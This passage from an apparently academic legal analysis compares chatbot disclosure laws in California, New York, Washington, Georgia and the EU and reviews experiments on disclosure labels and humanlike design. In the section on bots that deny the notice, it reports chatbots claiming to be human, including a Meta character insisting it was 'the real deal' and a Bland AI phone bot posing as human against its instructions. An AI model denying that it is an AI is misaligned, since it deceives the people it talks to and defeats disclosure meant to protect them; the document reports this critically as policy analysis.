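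SB 1001 also sets no penalty, a gap that ABTL's *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (2019) noted before the law took effect. Enforcers have to rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful business practices, and a breach of SB 1001 can count as one. The law firm Perkins Coie (2019) explained that SB 1001 gives no private right of action but that the Attorney General could seek up to $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law. The trade publication AdExchanger's *California's Anti-Bot Law Raises The Stakes For The Use Of AI Influencers* added that private citizens could ask for injunctions and restitution.

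In *People v. Robots*, Stricke described such lawsuits in detail, along with claims for fraudulent deceit. Stricke expected them to succeed mainly against commercial bots, discussed the constitutional limits on unmasking anonymous defendants, and concluded that the law would be stronger with its own enforcement provision.

Seven years on, no case under SB 1001 has become well known. When the Senate considered a replacement, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025) described the law's text and purpose without mentioning any case. This does not prove that the law has gone unenforced, because trial courts decide many cases without publishing an opinion, companies settle, and a complaint about unfair competition may list SB 1001 among several violations. An official can also get a company to add a label by sending a letter.

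We also can't infer from the lack of prominent cases whether people obey the law. People don't complain about a bot they took for a person, so successful deception and full compliance would both lead to few cases. The safer conclusion is that courts have given operators little help in working out what it means to deceive someone about "the content of the communication", whereas the landlords Korobkin discusses could learn from decided cases what "habitable" meant.

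The replacement, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (AB 410, 2025), would have removed the elements that are hardest to prove. It would have required anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously to ensure that the bot disclosed being a bot at first contact, answered truthfully when asked and did not try to mislead people about its identity. The Attorney General and local prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation.

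The Assembly passed the bill by 77 votes to 2, and Microsoft supported it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) records an objection from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that a notice duty covering harmless bots as well as deceptive ones would violate free speech. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 410* (2025) warned that a new penalty might bring lawsuits that "otherwise would not have been commenced", which suggests that officials expected few lawsuits under the existing law. In August 2025, a Senate committee held the bill back, leaving SB 1001 unchanged.

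### Notices by the clock

New York's law on AI companions, in force since 5 November 2025, applies regardless of intent. The New York Legislature's *Section 1702* (2025) requires the operator to tell the user, aloud or in writing, that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must give this notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues, but need not give the opening notice more than once a day.

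A user who has read a notice that a companion is software will usually still know it three hours later. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York lawmaker Alex Bores gave another reason to repeat the notice. He said people start to respond to AI as if it were human even when they know it isn't, and the reminder interrupts that process. The opening notice therefore addresses deception, while later ones are meant to limit attachment.

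Laws in Washington and Georgia require an opening notice to all users that they are talking to AI, then another every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. Washington's governor signed its law in March 2026, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Georgia Senate's *Majority Leader Jason Anavitarte Applauds Signing of SB 540* (2026) announced the signing of Georgia's law in May, and that law takes effect on 1 July 2027.

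The hourly interval between notices is exact, but the test for who receives them is less precise. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires hourly notices if the operator knows that the user is a minor or if the chatbot is directed to minors. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* (2026) also covers users whom the operator "reasonably should have known" to be minors, a flexible standard that determines which of two bright-line rules applies.

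The interval also depends on when an interaction starts and stops, which neither Washington nor Georgia defines. Suppose a user spends four and a half hours with a companion in one day, either without a break or in six 45-minute visits. If each visit counts as a new interaction, the minimum number of notices is as follows.

| Law | One unbroken session | Six visits |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 2 | 1 |
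| Washington and Georgia, adult | 2 | 6 |
| Washington and Georgia, minor | 5 | 6 |

A New York operator could try to avoid repeat notices by logging users out after two hours and 55 minutes and letting them straight back in. It could then argue that the three-hour period has restarted and that the day's opening notice has already appeared, so a user might chat all day after seeing only one notice. A court may well treat the whole day as one continuing interaction, but section 1702 has no anti-avoidance clause to make that certain. The same tactic would lead to more notices in Georgia, where the law requires one at the start of "each interaction or session".

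Washington falls somewhere between the two. An earlier draft, the Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2225*, required a notice when an interaction began and whenever the user started a new session. Legislators left the second requirement out of the final text, so an operator can argue that a user who returns after dinner is resuming the old interaction.

### When a reasonable person would be misled

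The California Legislature's *SB243* requires a notice to adults only if a reasonable person "would be misled to believe" that the chatbot is human, rather than at fixed intervals. This standard spares users uninformative notices.

The reasonable-person test is hard to apply because it is unclear what that person has already seen. Suppose a user downloads a persona app from a page headed "AI friends", which tells them that the personas are AI. A week later, the user's cousin picks up the tablet and sees only a photograph of a woman called Anna and the message "hi, I missed you". SB 243 refers to a person interacting with the chatbot, so the cousin's view should matter, but an operator can reply that a reasonable person would notice the name of the app.

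The statute's test is also whether a reasonable person "would" be misled, not whether one "could" be. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* paraphrases the test with "could", and AB 410 used "could" in its definition of a bot. If one in five sensible adults mistook Anna for a woman, a court might find that a reasonable person could be misled but doubt that a reasonable person would be. Even a good survey of users wouldn't settle whether the operator must disclose, because the statute doesn't set the share of people who must be misled.

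Many legislatures have nevertheless chosen some version of this test. The law firm ZwillGen compares SB 243's trigger with duties in Colorado, Utah, Maine and the EU. According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), Oregon's new law also includes a version of the test, while Washington requires the notice in every case.

Operators that serve several states will probably settle on the clearer duty. Perkins Coie observed of SB 1001 that a company often can't tell where the person it is talking to lives. From January 2027, a company that must show a notice to everyone in Washington will gain very little by working out whether a user in Oregon would be fooled without one. Companies may then follow Washington's rule in Oregon too, much as those that take Skadden's advice to disclose anyway would not need to apply California's test.

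### The European test of obviousness

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design interactive AI systems so that people learn they are interacting with AI, at the latest when the interaction begins. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. It is usually also the operator. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, with no extra time for products already on the market, and it covers nearly all interactive AI systems, not just companions.

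No notice is necessary if a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would find it obvious, given the circumstances and context, that the system is AI. (A separate exception covers systems that the law authorises for investigating crime.) Read on its own, the obviousness exception is a generous standard, because an operator could argue that everybody now expects the chat window on a shop's website to be AI.

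The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, reject that argument. The Commission argues that people who know that chatbots exist may still fail to recognise one, and that recognising them is getting harder as systems imitate people better. It limits the exception to cases where "almost no doubt" remains.

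The Commission asks operators to apply the test in steps. An operator first identifies everyone who is reasonably likely to encounter the system, which may be a much wider group than its intended customers. It then pictures an average member of that group, expecting less knowledge and alertness if the group includes children, elderly people or people with disabilities. Finally, it asks whether that person would find it obvious that they were dealing with AI. The operator can't use the exception if the system is open to the public and the public includes vulnerable people for whom this is less obvious.

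The Commission's examples show how little is left:

| Obvious, so no notice | Not obvious, so notice required |
|---|---|
| A coding assistant available only to professional developers | A helpdesk chatbot whose replies people may take for human ones |
| An internal assistant for trained staff who know that they are using AI | A realistic humanlike avatar or voice in virtual reality |
| A diagnostic tool for trained health professionals | A robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal |
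| A character in a single-player game that no other person can join | |

For consumer products, the Commission has turned a standard into something close to a rule that every chatbot needs a notice. Few adults take a famous general assistant for a human, but children can open it, so its operator should assume that it needs a notice. This is over-inclusive, but an unneeded notice adds only a line of text. Judgment still matters in workplaces, where an operator has to show that its audience is limited to professionals. An operator there can draw on EU consumer law decisions about the "average consumer", the concept on which the Commission says the test is modelled. California's courts have no comparable body of decisions about chatbots.

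The duty doesn't apply when an employee uses AI to help draft replies to customers, because the customer is dealing with the employee. A company might therefore also try to avoid the notice by hiring somebody to press "send" on thousands of machine-written messages. The Commission anticipated this and says the possibility of human intervention isn't enough. People must properly review the messages, send them and remain the customer's main contact.

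The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission (2026) said in its covering communication that the guidelines would apply once it had formally adopted them in all language versions. By November, the official web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (European Commission, 2026), described them as adopted and offered them in 23 languages.

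National market surveillance authorities enforce the duty, but the Commission's AI Office is responsible when the same company built both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duty is four months old, so a complaint filed on its first day could easily still be under investigation, and a Court of Justice judgment is probably years away.

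### One phone call under four laws

Suppose an AI agent phones a dental practice to book a check-up for a customer. It speaks in a natural voice, with pauses, and the receptionist never asks who is calling.

SB 1001 probably doesn't cover the call. The law concerns bots that communicate online, meaning on public-facing websites and applications, and an ordinary phone call uses neither. The agent also tells the truth about the content of its message, since Ms Novak does want an appointment on Thursday at ten. Another California rule, summarised in the Assembly committee's analysis of AB 410, requires a natural voice to introduce an automatic call, ask for consent and disclose any artificial voice in the recording that follows. But that rule concerns prerecorded messages, and this agent composes its sentences during the call.

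The laws that require disclosure at set intervals don't cover the call either. New York's applies only to AI companions, and an agent booking an appointment isn't building a relationship. Washington and Georgia define a user as somebody who interacts with the chatbot for personal use, which excludes a receptionist at work. A requirement to disclose every three hours would also have no effect on a two-minute call.

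SB 243 has the right trigger for an agent that only books appointments, because a reasonable receptionist would be misled into thinking it was human. But the law applies only to companion chatbots, and a court is unlikely to think that such an agent meets anyone's social needs.

Maine's Chatbot Disclosure Act applies to businesses that use AI chatbots, as Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) reports, and is not limited to companion chatbots. The law protects consumers, but in Ms Novak's case the business is being fooled. The Act would fit better if the practice used an agent to call its patients.

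Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act covers a phone call in which an AI agent makes a booking for someone. The Commission lists booking among the tasks for which agents must disclose that they are AI, and it extends the protection to people who answer on behalf of an organisation. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) highlights the specific wording on agents. The exception for cases where it is obvious that the caller is an AI doesn't apply, because a human-sounding voice makes this less obvious. The agent must also disclose whom it is acting for. "Hello, I'm an AI assistant calling for Ms Novak about a check-up" would meet both requirements. A tone at the start of the call would not be enough by itself.

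| Law | Who must act | When | In what form | Does it cover the call? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1001 | Anyone using a bot to deceive people for a sale or a vote | No fixed time; notice is a defence | Clear, conspicuous, reasonably designed to inform | Probably not |
| New York | Operator of an AI companion | At the start and every three hours | Clear and conspicuous, spoken or written | No |
| SB 243 | Operator of a companion chatbot | If a reasonable person would be misled | Clear and conspicuous | Probably not |
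| Article 50(1) | Company that develops or brands the system | By the first interaction, unless obvious | Clear, distinguishable and accessible | Yes |

Even the European duty is awkward to apply to phone calls, because the company that built the agent may not know in advance whether a person or another machine will answer. The Commission's solution is to design and instruct the agent to say that it is AI wherever it is reasonably likely to reach a person. The duty applies to each new person's first interaction, so if a receptionist passes the phone to the dentist, the agent should say so again if it notices the change of voice. Some receptionists may hang up on a machine, which would be hard on a customer who uses an agent because she can't speak on the phone.

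### Hidden notices

A company can comply with the wording of a notice requirement while ensuring that few people read the notice. Lawmakers can respond by regulating the notice's form. An earlier bill from the New York Legislature prescribed the notice's text and required written notices to use bold capital letters of at least 16 points. Compliance would have been easy to check, but pale grey capitals on a white screen could meet the size requirement, and 16-point type that is prominent on a phone is easy to miss on a television. The enacted law instead requires a "clear and conspicuous" notice, which covers both problems but leaves operators to judge what is conspicuous.

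The Commission combines a standard with examples, as Braithwaite recommends. Its guidelines say a notice is clear if people can notice and understand it, and distinguishable if they can easily tell it apart from what surrounds it. They then list practices that fail when used alone:

- a disclosure that appears only in the terms and conditions, a web address or the documentation;
- a vague label such as "assistant";
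- a general statement that services on the website use AI;
- a technical statement that the system uses large language models;
- a watermark that only software can detect.

The label "Assistant" is accurate, but it doesn't tell users whether they are talking to an AI, because a human can also be an assistant. An operator that reads the list knows that it needs something like "You are interacting with an AI system", preferably near the box where the user types. If a company invents a trick that isn't among the five on the list, authorities can still apply the general test.

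### Notices that become noise

A notice can also fail because people see it too often. If a fifteen-year-old in Georgia opens a companion app four times a day for half an hour each time, no session is long enough to trigger the hourly reminder, but the app must still show a notice at each opening. That adds up to 1,460 notices a year, all with the same information. The Commission calls this problem "banner blindness" and advises operators to adapt disclosures to the context so that people don't get used to them.

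The Commission considers one prominent notice before the first interaction enough in most cases, but expects periodic reminders where the risk is greater, such as with children, users in emotional distress, financial or health advice, and AI companions that people may come to depend on. It sets no interval for these reminders, so an operator can fit them to its users but can't be sure it has shown enough. An operator in Georgia knows exactly how many notices to show but has no say in whether they are useful.

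A legislature could keep a time-based rule but reduce the number of notices by requiring a reminder after each hour of total daily use, regardless of the number of visits. The fifteen-year-old would then get an opening notice and two reminders a day, for a total of three notices instead of the four Georgia requires. Both reminders would come after a long stretch of use. Operators would have to add up time across visits, which is easy for users with accounts. Experiments are needed to determine whether any reminder loosens an attachment.

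### Bots that deny the notice

Disclosure fails most directly when a chatbot contradicts its own label. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 410 quotes the magazine WIRED's tests of chatbots that Meta had modelled on celebrities. Each chat carried the words "Messages are generated by AI" under the character's picture. When a reporter asked Max, a character based on the chef Roy Choi, whether he was an AI, the chatbot replied "I'm the real deal, baby!" and denied it. Asked repeatedly, the chatbot still did not admit to being an AI. Meta's spokesperson responded that the company discloses the AI at the start of the conversation and under the character's name.

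Under SB 1001, that answer might nearly work as a defence, since disclosure removes liability. A prosecutor would reply that a label isn't reasonably designed to inform people if the chatbot contradicts it whenever someone asks. New York's section on notices doesn't address denials, so a companion that denies being AI ten minutes after its opening notice may not have to correct the impression for nearly three hours. SB 243 is better on paper, because it requires the operator to give notice again if the denial would mislead a reasonable person.

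Washington explicitly requires operators to take reasonable measures to keep an AI companion from claiming to be human or producing any output that "refutes or conflicts with" the disclosure notice. Georgia imposes a similar duty, but only for users the operator knows or should know are minors. An earlier draft from the Georgia General Assembly covered all users. The Commission expects disclosure whenever a user asks about the system's nature or the conversation suggests that the user is confused about it.

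Phone agents can fail in the same way. The Assembly committee describes a WIRED test of a customer-service bot from Bland AI, in a mock call from a dermatology office to a patient named Jessica. Testers easily got the bot to pose as a human, though it was instructed to disclose that it was AI. It told them that "Jessica won't even know she's talking to an AI agent". In a similar role-play, OpenAI's voice bot did not claim to be human. This suggests that operators can prevent much of such deception if they try, though one test of each bot is weak evidence.

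The notice and the denial call for different legal forms because software produces them differently. An operator can put the notice outside the language model, as a banner or a recorded opening sentence. It will then appear whatever the model generates, so a law can require it without exception. The Assembly committee considered the notice simple to program. The answer to "are you human?" comes from the model itself, and training and testing make false answers rarer but do not rule them out.

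Washington's legislators seem to have accepted this while drafting. Their earlier text said that operators "must prohibit and prevent" claims to be human, but the final law requires only reasonable measures to do so. The timing of disclosures is still governed by a rule, while the duty to prevent false denials became a standard. A regulator who finds one false claim to be human in a log will therefore still have to assess whether the operator took reasonable measures to prevent it.

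## Experiments on disclosure and humanlike design

Lawmakers who require a notice or ban a feature assume that the notice or feature affects the harm they want to prevent. A notice that doesn't change what users believe, feel or do helps nobody, even if operators comply perfectly. Psychologists, marketing researchers and political scientists have tested some of these assumptions on users, though few had a particular statute in mind.

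### People who think they are talking to a person

The largest effect of a notice comes from telephone sales. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a scripted sales call from either a human worker or a chatbot. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosing the chatbot's identity before the conversation reduced purchase rates by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent.

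A company that sells by phone therefore has a strong reason not to give notice. It is less clear whether the notice protected customers, because some may have turned down a product they would have liked. But it let them decide whether to deal with a machine, which is the purpose of Kennedy's formalities.

In the experiment, disclosing late in the call reduced the drop in sales, which supports a rule about when to disclose. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has one, but SB 1001 sets no time, so a company could try to disclose only after the pitch. Customers with prior experience of AI also reacted less negatively. Far more people have used chatbots now than in 2019, so the same experiment would probably show a smaller drop in sales today.

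Disclosure can also make people less cooperative, leaving both sides worse off. Scientific American's *People Don’t Learn to Trust Bots* describes a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, in which pairs of players repeatedly and simultaneously chose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. People cooperated more with bots that deceived them about being bots. A receptionist who learns that a caller is software may likewise be less helpful to the patient it is calling for.

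Disclosure also affects how close people feel to an AI, at least at first. For *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) ran two randomised studies with 492 participants, using questions that psychologists designed to make strangers feel close quickly. The replies came from other people or a language model, and the researchers varied whether they were labelled as human or AI. In emotional conversations, the model created more closeness than humans did, but only when participants believed it was human. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which every reply came from an AI. Participants similarly rated the replies as more empathetic when they were labelled as written by a human.

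### People who already know

Most people who open a chatbot already know that it is software, and a notice has much less effect on them. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) recruited 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July, just before Article 50 took effect. Each participant chatted with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card with the EU's AI label before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same card with the bot's instructions added, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal that it was trying to persuade.

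The bot moved people 12.6 points towards the policy on a 100-point scale when they saw no disclosure and 13.1 points when they saw the label. The researchers could rule out any effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Poor placement of the label doesn't explain this result, because 97.8% of the people who saw it remembered it afterwards. But 98–99% of every group, including the one without a label, said they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing a label.

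Labels may do little against persuasion even when they tell people something new. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* reports a 2025 survey experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The labels did not significantly change how persuasive the message was. This may be because readers judge an argument by its content, whereas how close they feel to a stranger, and whether they will buy from or cooperate with one, depends on who they think the stranger is. This explanation is a guess, since the experiments differ in many other ways.

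The group that saw the bot's instructions moved only 6.3 points, about half as far as the others. They also argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. Lawmakers could apply this finding to companion chatbots by requiring operators to disclose any instructions to prolong conversations or bring users back, since users may not know about them.

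A duty to describe a bot's aim and methods might still fail. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a short conversation with a political campaign, not a relationship, and warn that people may get used to the disclosure. They also can't say which part worked, since people learned about the bot's aim, its method and its orders to hide the aim all at once. Operators would write the descriptions themselves, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the duty should be binding and open to audit. Such a duty is harder to draft than one to display a fixed sentence, because someone has to check whether the description is true.

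### Reminders during long conversations

New York, Washington and Georgia require operators to remind users every few hours that they are talking to an AI, partly to keep them from becoming attached. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned users of companion chatbots to receive such reminders or not, so legislators chose intervals of one or three hours without knowing whether either works.

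Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that reminders that a chatbot isn't human may not work and could do harm. In an interview published by Michigan State University (Higley 2026, *How to signal chatbots aren't human*), Campos-Castillo points to several studies of people who became attached to chatbots even though they already knew the chatbots weren't human.

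The two researchers describe several ways reminders might make things worse. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip about them. Confiding strengthens attachment, so a reminder might lead people to confide more and become more attached. A lonely user might feel lonelier when told that their only confidant is a machine. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports their most serious worry, that a reminder could lead a vulnerable user to think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality.

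There is good evidence that people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine, including from the design experiments described below. The claim that reminders encourage confiding is weaker. If users already know that they are talking to a machine, another notice gives them no new reason to trust it with secrets. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a label that gave people no new information also did not change their warmth towards the bot, though few of them can have cared much about a campaign's chatbot.

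Interviews and chat records give some support to the worry that reminders could make users sad. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a qualitative study of companion users, one participant reported feeling "really sad that I'm venting to an AI". The participant felt this way without any legal notice, so a reminder might cause that feeling more often or have no added effect.

Other researchers are more hopeful. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), from the University of British Columbia, reports that researchers there think reminders within the chat could help, partly because some users don't know that chatbots aren't real. *CompanionSim* (2026), which collected Americans' ratings of chatbot behaviour in synthetic conversations, found that people liked a chatbot less, and trusted its competence less, when it mentioned being an AI. Legislators might welcome that effect, but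 people rating somebody else's conversation have no attachment to the chatbot, so the result is weak evidence about users who have talked to the same companion for a year.

This evidence makes an opening notice easy to defend, because it informs the few users who mistake the AI for a person. A repeated notice is harder to defend, and the laws' timing makes the possible harm worse, because New York's three-hour reminder may come due while a user is describing suicidal thoughts. Laestadius wants researchers to study when operators should pause reminders, and a statute could let operators postpone one while they direct a user to crisis help. Washington's hourly reminders for minors start in January 2027 and Georgia's in July. Operators could use the months between to collect the missing evidence by comparing how long minors in the two states use their apps.

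### A warm chatbot and a plain one

Bans on humanlike features rest on a different assumption, that the way a chatbot talks can harm its users. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, tested this assumption with 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. Everyone read two short conversations in which a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. In the relational version, the chatbot says "I care", expresses pride in the student and promises to be there "anytime". In the transparent version, it explains that AI doesn't experience feelings and talks about what many students go through. In both, the chatbot encourages the student to speak to the group.

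Two thirds of the adolescents with a preference (66.8%) chose the relational chatbot, 13.8% chose the transparent one and the rest liked both equally. Parents also leaned towards the relational chatbot, but 28.8% of them chose the transparent one. The adolescents' average ratings were:

| Rating out of 5 | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
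| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Kim and colleagues describe the two styles as similarly helpful because the difference in helpfulness wasn't statistically significant. But that difference (0.41) is larger than the difference in trust (0.31), which was significant. The plain style may well be less helpful to young users, and a larger sample might show this.

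Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had worse family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one. On an anxiety scale where 50 is average, they scored 51.3, compared with 44.9 for the other group. Depressive symptoms did not differ significantly. This is the finding most likely to impress a legislature, but it can't show that warm chatbots make adolescents anxious, because the researchers assigned the conversations and not the preferences. Anxious adolescents may be more drawn to warm chatbots. The participants also never talked to either chatbot, so the study couldn't test whether they would become dependent on one.

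The study also can't show which words mattered, because the relational version combines "I", sympathy, praise and a promise of constant company, and the student's own lines differ a little between the versions. Banning the promise alone might remove most of the closeness, or hardly any.

ARI's *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors* uses the study to argue for legislation. ARI, an AI policy advocacy group, wants Congress to make a plain style the default for users under 18, so that chatbots would not express emotions or promise loyalty. A verified guardian could switch the warmer style back on. When the evidence is this thin, a default is better than a ban because a family that finds the plain chatbot useless can change it. ARI also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to test how different kinds of reply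 affect people, which would help fill the gap that Kim and colleagues leave. But ARI goes too far in treating the warm style as unnecessary for everything useful that a chatbot does for minors.

### Four weeks with a friendlier model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues came closer to measuring dependence in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They gave a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults a chatbot to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to eager for a relationship. The eager versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have experiences and showed an interest in the user. They also varied whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions.

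People who talked to a relationship-seeking version of the AI felt about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and about 10 points better understood. They were also more interested in having an AI companion in future. All of them knew they were talking to an AI, and on average they still saw it as more of a tool than a friend. This is strong evidence that people can become attached without being deceived.

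In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth. Among all participants, 23% came to like the chatbot less over the month but mind its absence more, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who get a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one. For an app with a million users, that would be about 43,000 people. The estimate is much less certain than the averages, and minding the end of a daily chat is much less serious than addiction.

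The friendlier versions improved mood briefly after each session, but over the month they had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection. People who discussed personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that talking about politics helped a little and that personal talk changed nothing, but the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random. A trial this short could miss harms that build up over a year, or harms to the few people who talk to a companion for hours each night.

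Several findings make bright-line bans harder to write. Attachment peaked at a moderately relationship-seeking setting, and the most extreme version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little below that peak. A ban on only the most effusive declarations would therefore still allow the style that produced the most attachment.

Talking about personal matters raised people's reliance on the chatbot by about 9 points, while the relationship-seeking style raised it by 3. A rule about the chatbot's style doesn't affect whether users choose to talk about personal matters. Memory of earlier sessions made little difference to most outcomes, so on this evidence a ban on memory would do little to prevent attachment. Memory may still help to identify companion products, and New York's definition of an AI companion depends on it.

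Most trials on loneliness compare chatbots with something else rather than with each other. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people either chat with the companion app Replika or play games. Fortune (2026) reports a trial in which first-year college students texted every day with either a chatbot built to act like an "ideal friend" or a randomly chosen fellow student. Only those with a human partner became less lonely. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the bot expressed more empathy than the humans, and the researchers warned that they had not shown chatbots to be harmful. Such results may help someone decide whether to recommend a companion app, but a drafter can't use them to decide which of its features to forbid.

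### Features that don't reliably cause harm

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that humanlike design makes people trust AI too much. The 2,400 participants, in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States, chatted with an AI for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. The most humanlike version had a name such as Alex, used emojis, paused before answering and showed warmth. The least humanlike version had a robot icon and kept to the facts.

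People rated the humanlike version as more humanlike, by about 0.4 points out of 5, and wrote more to it, but on average they did not trust it more. In a game where they could entrust up to 100 points to the AI, they gave both versions almost the same amount. Brazilians reported more trust in some humanlike versions and Japanese participants reported less, but these differences are tentative because each version had about 100 people per country.

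In an earlier study in the same paper, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told 1,100 people in ten countries that they would talk to a chatbot, and instructed the chatbot not to pretend to be human. About 68% still found it somewhat or completely humanlike. Asked to explain their impressions, people mentioned the flow of the conversation and the speed of the replies, and almost nobody mentioned consciousness. A chatbot can therefore obey a ban on claiming to be human and still seem like a person, though the ban remains worthwhile because it keeps the chatbot from lying about what it is.

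Competence seems to increase trust in a chatbot more than warmth does. For *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) recruited 115 people in Los Angeles, with an average age of 21, and varied how warm and how competent the chatbot was for 58 of them. Trust rose by 2.3 points out of 7 from the least to the most competent version, and by 0.6 from the coldest to the warmest. Warmth did more than competence to make the chatbot seem human, but most of its effect came from the step between cold and moderately warm.

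The other 57 people talked to versions of a chatbot that differed in two kinds of empathy. Recognising the user's feelings increased trust, but appearing to share them did not. On this evidence, replacing "I hate that happened to you" with "being ignored can be upsetting" would do little to prevent misplaced trust. However, the participants were mostly students in one city, and they rated the chatbot after only a couple of exchanges. Google employees also co-wrote both this paper and the one by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues. Google sells chatbots, so replications by researchers outside the company would be useful.

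### What a drafter can fix in advance

Notices work best at preventing people from mistaking an AI for a person, so lawmakers have the strongest grounds for requiring one at the start of any interaction where that might happen. Most American notice laws instead cover companion chatbots, whose users mostly know they are talking to an AI. They omit AI phone agents, even though people on these calls often don't know they are talking to one. Requiring a notice at the start of these calls would do more than requiring more frequent reminders.

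For adults, the evidence doesn't support a flat ban on names, emojis, natural pauses, memory, first-person speech or ordinary warmth. Some of these features had no effect on the outcome that worries lawmakers, some worked differently in different countries, and researchers tested others only in combination. No trial described here isolated the effect of the word "I". Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested only text and think a voice or body might provoke stronger reactions, so their findings can't settle whether to ban humanlike voices.

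Lawmakers have better grounds for restricting chatbots from professing love to minors or promising them constant company. Kirk and colleagues found that a style containing such cues increases attachment in adults, and Kim and colleagues found that young adolescents feel closer to a chatbot that uses them. Neither trial shows that the cues harm minors, so a ban would be a precaution, and legislatures should plan to revise the list of banned cues. Public Citizen's model law also bans prompting minors to return for emotional support. None of these experiments tested such prompts, but an operator could easily do so by switching them off for a random half of its users and comparing how much time the two halves spend on the app.

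## Open standards against emotional dependence and manipulation

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a moderately friendly chatbot made people more attached than an effusive one did. A list of banned phrases would miss that chatbot, because no single message it writes is objectionable. To regulate dependence itself, lawmakers need wording that covers conduct nobody has listed, and many have chosen open standards. China forbids operators from inducing dependence in users of any age. Most American states with companion chatbot laws require "reasonable measures" to protect minors, but the United States has no comparable statute for adults.

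### How an open standard gets its content

Lawmakers, regulators, companies and courts each add to what an open standard means. The legislature enacts general wording, which a regulator may explain in guidance or partly turn into binding rules. Companies build products around their own reading of the wording, and some of their practices become industry norms. Courts or officials then decide cases, and other operators can compare their products with the ones that broke the law.

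Suppose a statute forbids a chatbot to "exploit a user's attachment". A regulator might issue guidance that a character must not act hurt when a minor logs off. Operators might go further and cut every farewell to one word to avoid becoming the test case. If a court then held that "see you tomorrow" was harmless, longer farewells would return. Operators could now answer most questions about farewells by reading the guidance and the ruling, though the statute itself would be unchanged.

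Companies have to release products before courts decide anything, and often before guidance appears, so their guesses about what a standard requires may become its accepted meaning. Regulators also borrow from existing industry practice. One factor in Colorado's proposed rules on sexual content is whether others in the industry already use comparable safeguards. If the whole industry does little, that factor makes it easier for each company to do little too.

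### A standard, a rule and a ban in one Chinese law

China's Interim Measures apply a standard, a rule and a ban to the same companies from the same day, 15 July 2026.

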